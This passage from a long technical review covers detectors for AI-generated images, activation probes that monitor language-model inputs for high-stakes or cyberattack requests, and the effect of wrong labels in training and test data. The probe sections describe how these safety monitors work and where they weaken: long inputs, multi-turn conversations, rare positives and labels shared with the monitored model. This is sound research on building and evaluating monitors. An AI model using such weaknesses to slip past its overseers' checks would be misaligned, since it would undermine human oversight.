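| SimplicityPrevails (2026) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| SaySee (2026) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

SimplicityPrevails is a simple linear classifier on top of the features of DINOv3, the Meta image model that also did well on ImageNet-C. SaySee is Xu and colleagues' own method, and it needs no generated images for training. It uses a model that connects images with text, like those in LR0.FM, and works in three steps:

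1. The software converts pairs of descriptions such as "an AI-generated painting of an animal" and "a painting of an animal made by a human artist" into numbers. The average difference between the two sides of a pair is a direction, w.
2. It converts the picture into a list of numbers, z, and measures how far z lies along w.
3. It estimates from z what kind of picture it is and how someone compressed it, then subtracts b(z), the amount by which those conditions shift the scores of real pictures.

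The final score is z · w − b(z). The third step raised the AUC in the worst format pairing from 0.90 to 0.95.

The method depends on what the underlying model has already learned. Using only the phrases "an AI-generated image" and "a real image", the recent model PE-Core reached an AUC of 0.96 over all 24 sets, while an older CLIP model reached 0.56. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may have originally been trained on more AI-generated images with descriptions.

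They also trained a linear classifier on top of the same underlying model that SaySee uses, with about 320,000 images from a dataset built around one older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. It was almost as good as SaySee on the standard benchmarks (0.99 against 1.00) but fell further behind on the recent generators (0.91 against 0.96). This fits the idea that training on one generator's output teaches a detector to look for traces that later generators don't leave.

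These results come from the method's inventors and do not include detection rates at a 1% or 5% false-positive rate. SaySee's balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold averaged 93.7%, but it was only 58.8% on one set of recent images, even though the AUC there was 0.88. A threshold chosen in advance can therefore still fail badly on new data.

### Activation probes trained on synthetic conversations

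A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Because the model already computes them when it answers a user, a probe adds very little computation.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first examples relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent varied situations and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting program could classify from a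 few words.

Their main probe reads layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With a_s as the activations for token s, it computes

score = Σ_s w_s (v · a_s), where w_s = exp(q · a_s) / Σ_t exp(q · a_t)

The probe uses two learned lists of numbers: v scores how strongly each token suggests high stakes, and q determines how much weight that token gets. Each list has 8,192 numbers, so the probe has about 16,000 in total, compared with 70 billion in the language model.

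McKenzie and colleagues tested it on six other datasets, including medical notes, chats between people and AI assistants, and posts about mental health. The average AUC was above 0.91. Medium-sized language models given the same task had a similar AUC but used about a million times as much computation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model found 55%.

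GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels. The test also left out ambiguous conversations, which a deployed monitor would have to classify.

For the four datasets with spare examples, McKenzie and colleagues continued training the probe on a few conversations of the same kind as the test data. Thirty-two were enough to clearly improve the probe, and with more it overtook Llama 3.3 70B prompted to do the same job. The extra training did not change the activations, so the errors it removed were mismatch loss. Even with 256 real examples, a probe first trained on synthetic ones did better than a probe trained only on the real ones.

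### Longer inputs to Gemini

A difference in input length can also be a domain shift. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, partly because of how they combined their scores for individual tokens. In a plain average, any one passage has less influence the more other text there is. The attention-weighted average in the formula above instead raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

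Kramár and colleagues found that training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so they changed how the probe combines token scores instead. One new design, MultiMax, has several sets of learned weights and adds up the highest token score from each. Another averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. MultiMax was more accurate on long inputs than earlier designs, even though its training data contained none.

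Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a better probe design. Conversations with several turns remained difficult. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro prompted to classify the input, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

### The effect of rare positives

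McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the conversations were high-stakes. In practice, such conversations are usually rare, so false alarms are a bigger problem, as with the rare bird calls discussed earlier.

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 conversations, of which 1% are positive, and detects 90% of the positives. With a false-positive rate of 1%:

- correct flags: 90% of 1,000 = 900
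- false flags: 1% of 99,000 = 990
- share of flags that are correct: 900 / 1,890 = 48%

Now suppose that real traffic is messier than the test data and the false-positive rate rises to 5%, while detection stays at 90%:

- correct flags: still 900
- false flags: 5% of 99,000 = 4,950
- share of flags that are correct: 900 / 5,850 = 15%

Reviewers now have three times as many flags to read and find no additional positives. On a balanced test set, the same change would lower the share of correct flags only from 99% to 95%. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of the flags to be correct at the real proportions.

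A smaller share of flags would be correct at the measured detection rates. If 1% of conversations were positive, 30% of the high-stakes probe's flags would be correct at 43% detection and a 1% false-positive rate. The image detector IAPL found 13.5% of the NTIRE fakes at a 5% false-positive rate, so if 1% of images were fake, less than 3% of its flags would be correct.

Checking the flagged examples with a second classifier can help, because false flags from the first stage then only use some computing time. If the second classifier also detected 90% of positives and wrongly flagged 5% of negatives, and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would keep 810 correct flags and about 248 false ones out of the 5,850. The share of correct flags would rise from 15% to 77%, but the second classifier would miss 90 positives that the first had detected.

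Two classifiers that learned from similar examples would probably share some mistakes, which would make the gain from combining them smaller. McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence that probes and language models make different mistakes. They sent the conversations about which the probe was least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. This worked better than the probe alone, even with some language models that were less accurate than the probe. Kramár and colleagues had a similar result when they passed the 8% of inputs with intermediate probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

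## Wrong labels in the training data

Wrong training labels can lower accuracy even when the inputs are neither degraded nor unfamiliar. The harm depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number.

### Random, class-dependent and input-dependent errors

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, distinguish three patterns. The examples below come from Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*:

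- Random noise: every label has the same chance of being wrong. A clerk who enters loan records may occasionally hit the wrong key.
- Class-dependent noise: the chance depends on the true class. If the authorities recheck people who receive food stamps more strictly than people who don't, more recipients than non-recipients may end up in the wrong category.
- Input-dependent noise: the chance also depends on the input. Doctors may wrongly assume that an overweight patient has diabetes.

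According to Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, real annotation errors are mostly input-dependent, because people find some images more ambiguous than others. The errors in Xeno-Canto's file-level bird labels are also input-dependent, since a label is wrong exactly when the bird is silent in the excerpt.

### Random flips with two classes

Let p be the probability that an input is positive, and let η be the share of labels that flip at random. A recorded positive is either a true positive whose label survived or a negative whose label flipped, so its probability is

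p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

With p = 0.7 and η = 0.2, this gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. The best answer is still "positive". Subtracting one half from both sides shows that this holds in general:

noisy probability − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

As long as η is below ½, the noisy probability is on the same side of ½ as the true one. Ranking the inputs by either probability gives the same order, so a classifier that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would have the same AUC as one that learned the true ones. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random noise also preserves the order of decision rules ranked by error, so the rule with the lowest true error has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels.

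The probabilities themselves are wrong, though. At η = 0.2, an input that is certainly positive gets a score of 0.8, so a detector with a threshold of 0.9 would never raise an alarm.

### One-sided errors

Now suppose that annotators record 40% of positives as negative but make no mistakes on negatives. An input with p = 0.7 gets a positive label with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so "negative" is now the more likely label. The same happens for every p between 0.5 and 0.83. The order of the inputs is still correct, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would restore the right decisions, but a developer has to know the error rate to choose that threshold.

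One-sided errors do not cause this damage when the input determines the class. If p is 1, the noisy probability is 0.6, which is still above one half. *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) notes that the standard proof for random flips extends to two different flip rates if both are below one half and the input determines the true label. But degraded inputs often leave the class uncertain. A sharp photograph with p = 0.98 would have a noisy probability of 0.59 and still be classified correctly, while a blurred version with p = 0.7 would fall to 0.42 and be misclassified.

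### More than two classes

If a dataset has ten classes and half the labels are wrong at random, the correct label is still by far the most common. Among the examples of any one class, 50% have the correct label and about 6% have each of the nine others. If the errors always go to the same wrong class, that label also appears on 50% of the examples, so the correct label is no longer the most common.

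Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, tested both patterns on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. They lengthened the training as they added errors, so that the network saw the same number of correct labels each time. Its accuracy was:

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, same wrong class | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, same wrong class |
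|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% | 61.7% | 33.4% |

When up to 33% of the labels were wrong, systematic errors were not clearly worse than random ones. At 50%, where right and wrong labels were equally common, systematic errors roughly halved the accuracy.

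### How many more examples random noise requires

Random noise leaves the best rule unchanged but makes it harder to find. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out the cost for a learner that chooses, from a finite set of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule with true error rate d disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d

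At η = 0.2, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 26%. With clean labels, the two rates would be 0% and 10%. The noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η, reducing it from 10 percentage points to 6.

The random variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so finding a gap 0.6 times as large takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many. Angluin and Laird's bound on the number of examples is accordingly proportional to

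ln(N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

where N is the number of rules and the chosen rule has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Compared with the same formula at η = 0, the cost is:

| Labels flipped | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

A better algorithm cannot avoid this factor. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound that also grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², even for learners that receive their examples as quantum states.

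The bound assumes that the set contains the correct rule and that the labels flip independently. The learner also needs an upper limit on η, and Angluin and Laird show how to estimate one. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with at least as many, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is a good estimate of η.

### Errors concentrated on some inputs

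When the error rate varies between inputs, the rule that best fits the labels can be wrong even if most labels are right. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of input, a and b, whose correct label is always positive. Kind a makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels flipped, while kind b makes up 90% and has 48% flipped. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that labels kind a negative and kind b positive disagrees with only 47.2%, and more data would only make this wrong rule more likely to be chosen.

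Labelling errors in degraded recordings could produce this pattern. Suppose annotators miss 10% of loud bird calls and 60% of faint ones. Only 40% of the clips with faint calls have a positive label, so a classifier that fits the labels learns to predict "no call" for all of them. It does well on loud calls and fails on faint ones, which could look like information loss even if the faint calls are perfectly recognisable. More recordings labelled by the same annotators would not help, because they would contain the same errors.

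Deliberate errors are even worse. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of rule sets, an opponent who controls 5% of the examples can stop any algorithm from guaranteeing an error rate of 5% or less.

### Memorisation and early stopping

Random errors are fairly harmless only if the classifier averages over many similar examples. A large neural network has enough parameters to fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. The simplest classifier that does this copies the label of the most similar training example. If the classes are well separated and 20% of the labels are wrong at random, it mislabels 20% of new inputs. Taking a majority vote of the 15 most similar examples would reduce that to about 0.4%.

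Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues (2020) assume in *TrustNet* that a network with enough capacity reproduces the noise in this way. If half the trucks are mislabeled in training, for example, it would misclassify half of new trucks. They tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with three patterns of error, scoring the network against labels with the same errors. Measured accuracy was within 9 percentage points of the prediction at every noise level.

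Peng and Jin's network did much better than this, reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when half the labels were wrong at random. One likely reason is that their software drew new errors throughout training, so the network had no fixed wrong label to memorise for each image. Their result probably understates the harm from errors that stay the same.

Memorisation happens mainly late in training. Each training step changes the network's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on a batch of examples. Peng and Jin measured this direction for individual examples in GPT-2, a small language model, before training. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, was 0.52 between correct examples and about 0 between examples with random errors. The changes from correct examples therefore add up, while those from random errors largely cancel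 out, which would explain why a network learns the general pattern before the individual exceptions.

Early stopping makes use of this by regularly measuring accuracy on a separate validation set during training and keeping the version of the network that scores best, before it has memorised many of the wrong labels. The method works best with clean validation labels, and it protects less against systematic errors because these do not cancel out. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also cite a study in which early stopping improved accuracy without reliably improving calibration.

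A larger dataset can also help. Peng and Jin trained an image classifier on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. When they replaced half the labels with random wrong ones and kept the amount of training the same, accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 71.1%. On a subset with 100 of the 1,000 classes, it fell from 64.5% to 45.9%, even though they allowed enough extra training to keep the number of correct labels used constant. The full set has more classes as well as more images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from size alone.

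### Loss correction

If developers know how the labels go wrong, they can build that into training. A noise matrix lists the probability of each recorded label for each true class. For the earlier one-sided example it is:

| True class | Recorded as positive | Recorded as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Negative | 0 | 1 |

In one common form of loss correction, the network estimates the true probability p, and the software multiplies this estimate by the matrix and compares the result, here 0.6p, with the labels. For inputs with 42% positive labels, the best fit is p = 0.7, so the network learns the true probability even though some labels are wrong.

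The correction is accurate only if the matrix is. If developers thought that annotators missed 20% of positives instead of 40%, the network would learn 0.42/0.8 = 0.53, and if they thought 50%, it would learn 0.84. Ghiassi and colleagues estimate the pattern of errors from a trusted set, a tenth of the training data for which experts have supplied the true labels alongside the recorded ones. They assume that the rest of the data has the same pattern. With many classes, even a trusted set of this size provides little data for estimating the matrix. A tenth of CIFAR-100 is about 50 images per class, and each row of the matrix has 99 free numbers.

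A single matrix also assumes that the error rate depends only on the class. In the bird example, suppose one call in ten is faint. Annotators then miss 15% of calls on average. A correction based on that average raises the probability for faint calls from 0.40 to only 0.40/0.85 = 0.47, so the classifier still outputs "no call".

### Filtering suspect examples

Other methods try to find the wrong labels and remove them. Most rely on early training, when the network has learned the general pattern but not the exceptions. If an example has a high loss at that stage, its label doesn't fit the pattern, so these methods drop the example or give it less weight. In a variant called co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects the low-loss examples that the other learns from.

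Some methods for handling label noise assume that wrong labels are harder for a network to fit than correct ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) tested this assumption with labels that were wrong because the images were degraded. When the wrong label was plausible for the degraded image, the network fitted it as easily as a correct one, and these methods failed.

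Filtering can also discard correctly labelled examples. A blurred photograph may have a high loss only because it is hard to classify. Dropping such photographs leaves a sharper training set, which could increase the mismatch loss on blurred inputs.

### Fifteen tabular datasets

Jackson and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels on tables of data about people, such as medical and financial records. They trained 22 kinds of model on 15 datasets, first flipping labels at random. For five of the models, the average results were:

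| Model | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 30–40% flipped | AUC, no flips | AUC, 30–40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT | 85.4% | 84.3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| CatBoost | 85.1% | 83.6% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| FT Transformer | 85.1% | 84.0% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ResNet | 83.8% | 82.0% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Support vector machine | 83.4% | 78.1% | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Accuracy understates the damage because one class is rare in several of the datasets. Random flips can also leave most of the examples labeled as the rare class mislabeled. If 1% of people have a disease and 20% of labels flip, about 96% of the people labeled as having the disease are healthy.

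Jackson and colleagues then flipped 30% of the labels within one subgroup of each dataset, mostly in one direction. For example, they recorded some poor people with high blood pressure as not having it. These errors affected only about 7% of all labels, but they lowered ResNet's AUC by an average of 4.4%. On the blood-pressure data, they also reduced CatBoost's accuracy more than random errors did at the same overall rate. This is unsurprising, since recording 30% of positives as negatives turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.49, which is below 0.5.

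Overall accuracy can hide this damage. On an unemployment dataset, accuracy stayed at about 97% after the biased label flips, but for logistic regression, the gap between two groups' true positive rates rose from about 0.16 to 0.79.

The benchmark includes test data from the training distribution and from shifted distributions, such as other groups of people. The printed results don't separate the two, so they don't show whether wrong labels do more harm after a domain shift. Label noise can also reverse the usual link between clean and shifted accuracy, which a later section covers.

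### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Wrong training labels also make it harder to detect when an input belongs to none of the known classes. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how familiar it is. The simplest detector uses the probability that the classifier assigns to its top class, on the assumption that a low probability means an unfamiliar input.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 such detectors on 396 image classifiers. Some of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 images that three crowd workers had each labeled. About 9% of the labels were wrong when chosen by majority vote, and 40% were wrong when the worst of the three was used. The test labels were always clean, so errors in the test set did not affect the results.

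When 9% of the training labels were wrong, detectors' median AUC for telling CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, such as house numbers and pictures of food, fell by more than 5%. This was mainly because most detectors could not tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had got wrong. The simplest detector's median AUC on that task was about 0.5, no better than chance. Detectors therefore confuse more familiar images with unfamiliar ones when the classifier makes more mistakes.

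At a given error rate, the pattern of errors made little difference to the classifiers' accuracy, but random errors harmed the detectors most. The result for tabular data was the opposite. Random errors pull every probability towards the middle, as in the formula for two classes, so the classifier becomes less confident about all familiar images. When the errors are concentrated in certain classes or kinds of image, the classifier can stay confident about the rest.

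Detectors that compare an image's features with those of the training images held up best. The best result for GRAM, one of these detectors, fell from 0.94 with clean labels to 0.89 when 40% of the labels were wrong, while the simplest detector's best result fell from 0.91 to 0.82.

### A small clean set or a large noisy one

When errors are random and a fraction η of the labels are wrong, one noisy label is worth roughly (1 − 2η)² clean ones. At a 20% error rate, a noisy label is worth about 0.36 clean ones, so noisy labels are the better purchase if they cost less than 36% as much. If they cost a tenth as much, they are the better purchase as long as fewer than about 34% are wrong.

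A large noisy dataset can also be more useful in practice than a small clean one. Some of the detectors in Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' study need average features for each class. Those that measure distance to the nearest class worked better with averages from the large noisy training set than with averages from a small clean set, even when over 30% of the training labels were wrong. GRAM did slightly better with the clean set.

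The exchange rate breaks down when the errors are systematic, because buying more labels does not average them out. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on yes-or-no versions of language tasks. A correct label cost an imaginary $1, and a weak label, produced by a much smaller language model, cost $0.10. The model trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. The best results for each budget were:

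| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A small budget didn't cover enough correct labels to train the model. At $257, the best plan spent about half the money on correct labels and half on weak ones. At $1,025, it spent only about 4% on weak labels, because adding more no longer helped. This would be expected if the smaller model keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

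Developers with a large noisy dataset can sometimes get better results by training on only part of it. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026) ranked aerial images of buildings by the estimated quality of their labels. Training on the top-ranked half often gave better results than training on all the images, although the label errors in that test were artificial.

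Pretraining also favours small clean sets, because a model that already has the relevant knowledge needs few examples to apply it. Mallen and Belrose found that ten correct labels were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92% accuracy on a set of exam questions, and they found no budget at which adding weak labels helped.

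## Wrong labels in the test data

A wrong label in the test set usually lowers a classifier's score, because the classifier gets no credit for a right answer, but it can also raise the score. Degraded inputs tend to get more wrong labels, so part of a drop in accuracy on noisy data may come from the labels.

### Measured accuracy with independent errors

Let a be a classifier's true accuracy and e the share of test labels that are wrong. With two classes, the classifier's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If the classifier and the annotators make their mistakes independently,

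measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose that a classifier is 95% accurate on clean data, where 2% of the labels are wrong, and 90% accurate on noisy data, where 15% are wrong. Its scores are:

- clean: 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2%
- noisy: 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78.0%

The score fell by 15.2 points, although the classifier's true accuracy fell by only 5. If 2% of the labels had been wrong in both tests, the noisy score would have been 88.4%, so the worse labels account for 10.4 points of the drop. Even a perfect classifier would have scored only 85% on the noisy test.

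Tests that use deliberately damaged photographs or speech avoid most of this problem because they reuse the labels of the undamaged originals. The share of wrong labels is the same before and after the damage, and these errors make the drop in accuracy look slightly smaller. With two classes and 5% wrong labels, a true drop of 20 points would appear as 18.

Label errors can distort other measures more than accuracy. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that detects 80% of positives and correctly rejects 80% of negatives. If 10% of the cases are positive and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, half of the recorded positives are really negatives, and the measured detection rate falls to 50%. The measured rejection rate for negatives hardly changes, at 79%.

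### Recovering the true accuracy

Rearranging the formula gives

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the noisy test, this is (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 90%. But the answer depends heavily on e. It would be 85% if the developers believed that 10% of the labels were wrong, and 97% if they believed that 20% were. Even if they carefully rechecked 200 labels and found 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for e would run from about 10% to 20%.

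Wrong labels also make a test less precise. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, worked out how many noisy test examples it takes to estimate accuracy as precisely as one perfectly labelled example would, when the error rate is known and the errors are independent. They found that the number can be surprisingly low. In the example above, it is about 3.9. For a classifier with 99% true accuracy, it would be about 27, because label errors would far outnumber the classifier's own mistakes.

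Several annotators can partly make up for the lack of a reliable one. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, gives methods for estimating accuracy and other measures from conflicting labels when the annotators' error rates are known. Su found that several mediocre annotators can provide as much information as one expert.

### Mistakes shared by the classifier and the annotators

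If the errors are not independent, the score also depends on c, the share of examples on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. With two classes,

measured accuracy = a − e + 2c

For a true accuracy of 90% and 15% wrong labels, the possibilities include:

| Share of examples where both are wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 1.5% (independent errors) | 78% |
| 5% | 85% |
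| 7.5% | 90% |
| 10% | 95% |

The score overstates the true accuracy when more than half of the wrong labels fall on examples that the classifier also gets wrong. The correction for independent errors then fails badly. It would turn a measured accuracy of 85% into an estimate of 100%, and 95% into an impossible 114%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several more elaborate corrections from medicine, and all performed poorly when a diagnostic test and its reference tended to make the same mistakes.

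Shared mistakes can make a very poor classifier look good. Foody simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 50%, no better than tossing a coin. In the simulation, 30% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier got all of those cases wrong too. By the formula above, its measured accuracy would be 50 − 30 + 60 = 80%. In a less extreme example, *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* calculates that correlated errors could raise a test's apparent detection rate from 80% to 96%.

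Wrong labels can also reverse a comparison between models. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, consider two spam filters with true error rates of 0.5% and 1.0%. If 6% of the labels are wrong, the better filter's measured error could be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and the worse one's from 5.0% to 7.0%. In their own data, though, ranking 17 filters by web users' labels, about 6.7% of which were wrong, gave the same order as careful labels except for two swaps between neighbours.

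A model and its test labels are likely to share mistakes when the same annotators labelled the training data, or when annotators saw a model's suggestions. This may have happened with the high-stakes probe from the earlier section, since GPT-4o labelled both its training and test data. Poor inputs can also cause shared mistakes without any such link, as when the annotator and the classifier both miss a faint bird call.

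### Labelling degraded inputs

*Assessing inter-annotator agreement from collaborative annotation campaign in marine bioacoustics* (Nguyen Hong Duc, Torterotot and colleagues, 2020) measured how noise affects human labels. Six people marked whale calls in the same 50 hours of underwater recordings, and the researchers compared the results with an existing set of expert annotations. The number of blue whale "D-calls" ranged from about 700 to more than 1,000, depending on the annotator.

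Agreement on these calls, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.36 at the lowest signal-to-noise ratios to 0.52 at the highest. When the background was at least as strong as the call, up to 40% of the marked calls were marked by only one annotator. When the call was stronger, about 20% were. The pattern did not hold for a similar fin whale call, on which the annotators hardly agreed at any noise level. When two annotators disagree about whether a call is present, at least one of them must be wrong, though we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

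*Extensive data engineering to the rescue* describes how the developers of an insect-call detector reviewed its apparent false positives, the detections that matched no human annotation. A substantial number were real but faint calls that the analysts had missed, or had left out because the calls did not meet their criteria. Other sounds were too degraded for the reviewers to tell whether they were insect calls.

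According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *AI better than humans at detecting blue whale calls*, one detector is more accurate than experienced whale acousticians, whose labels would normally serve as the reference. A test that treated one acoustician's labels as the truth could not show this, because the acoustician would score 100% by definition.

An alternative is to treat people and software as equally fallible observers. Aulich, Balcazar and colleagues, in *Multi-observer passive acoustic recordings, analyst annotations, and automated detections*, published about 200 hours of Antarctic recordings that three analysts and two detectors had searched independently. One researcher then judged some of the detections true or false. The data are meant for capture-recapture analysis, which ecologists also use to count animals. In its simplest form:

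1. The first analyst marks 60 real calls and the second marks 50, of which 40 are the same.
2. The second analyst therefore found 40 of the first one's 60 calls, or two thirds.
3. If the second analyst also found two thirds of all the calls, there were 50 / (2/3) = 75.

The first analyst would then have missed 15 of the 75 calls. This simple estimate of the total is too low if everyone tends to miss the same faint calls. The dataset therefore includes signal-to-noise ratios, which researchers can use to estimate how detection changes with call strength.

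### Errors in ten standard test sets

Wrong labels are common in reference data too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined the test data of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Software flagged examples whose labels did not fit a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

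"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for the drawings of QuickDraw, with 5.8% for ImageNet. These are minimums because workers checked only the examples flagged as likely errors. When experts also checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found problems with 16% of the labels, often because the picture showed more than one class. This suggested that the total for ImageNet was closer to 20%.

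Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but on the mislabelled images alone the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first at predicting the original wrong labels but 29th on the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. If the share of mislabelled images in the test set had been about 9% instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels.

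Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes more fully. That would be a case of shared errors, but how they chose the images may explain part of the reversal. For ImageNet, a ResNet-50 suggested the corrections, and the subset contains only images for which the workers accepted its suggestion. This selection probably favours ResNet-50, which came second on the corrected labels, and the similar ResNet-18.

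### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Benchmark builders often make a harder test by keeping only the examples that current models fail. The pictures may be difficult, but a model also "fails" when it answers correctly and the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often this happens, using 103 classifiers and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

People have relabelled all of these images twice. In the newer project, ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counts an original label as wrong if its class is not among those objects, which makes 11.1% of the labels wrong. An older relabelling, ReaL, gives 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images.

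The share of wrong labels rises steeply as the selection gets stricter:

| Images kept | Share of all images | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 24% | 28% |
| At least 50 of 66 classifiers fail | 11% | 42% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

All 66 classifiers, which are networks trained on ImageNet's own labels, failed on the same 1,892 images. The relabelling gave a clear verdict on 1,833 of these. Besides the 61% with wrong labels, another 26% were correctly labelled but showed several objects, so a model could correctly name one of them and still get no credit. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, the kind of image a hard benchmark is meant to collect.

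By these figures, all 66 classifiers failed on about 21% of the mislabelled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones, so label errors are concentrated among the images they all failed on. For the other 79% of mislabelled images, at least one classifier gave the recorded wrong answer. With 1,000 classes, that would be unlikely if the label errors were random, so many of them are probably mistakes that classifiers also make.

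Each time the number of remaining images halved, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern using the 66 classifiers and predicted the results for 36 others with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. Guo also tested the curve on the selection rule of ImageNet-D, an existing benchmark of images that four models all fail. When this rule was applied to the ImageNet validation images, 41.4% of the selected images had wrong labels, close to the predicted 41.5%. The prediction was too low for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs, where 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed had wrong labels, compared with a predicted 46%.

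Wrong labels can make models look much weaker than they are. On the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, the 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. Guo kept only the 444 images that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled class and nothing else. The models averaged 44% on these. These images were still hard, since the same models averaged 79% on all the validation images.

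ImageNet-A is a counterexample. It contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong when it could choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. When Guo applied a similar rule to the validation images, 24% of the images kept had wrong labels, far below the predicted 60%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the rule kept three times as many images, and 28% of their labels were wrong. Limiting the choice prevents confusions with the other 800 classes, which seem to be about as common for correctly labelled images as for mislabelled ones, so it reduces the number of images kept but changes the share of wrong labels only slightly.

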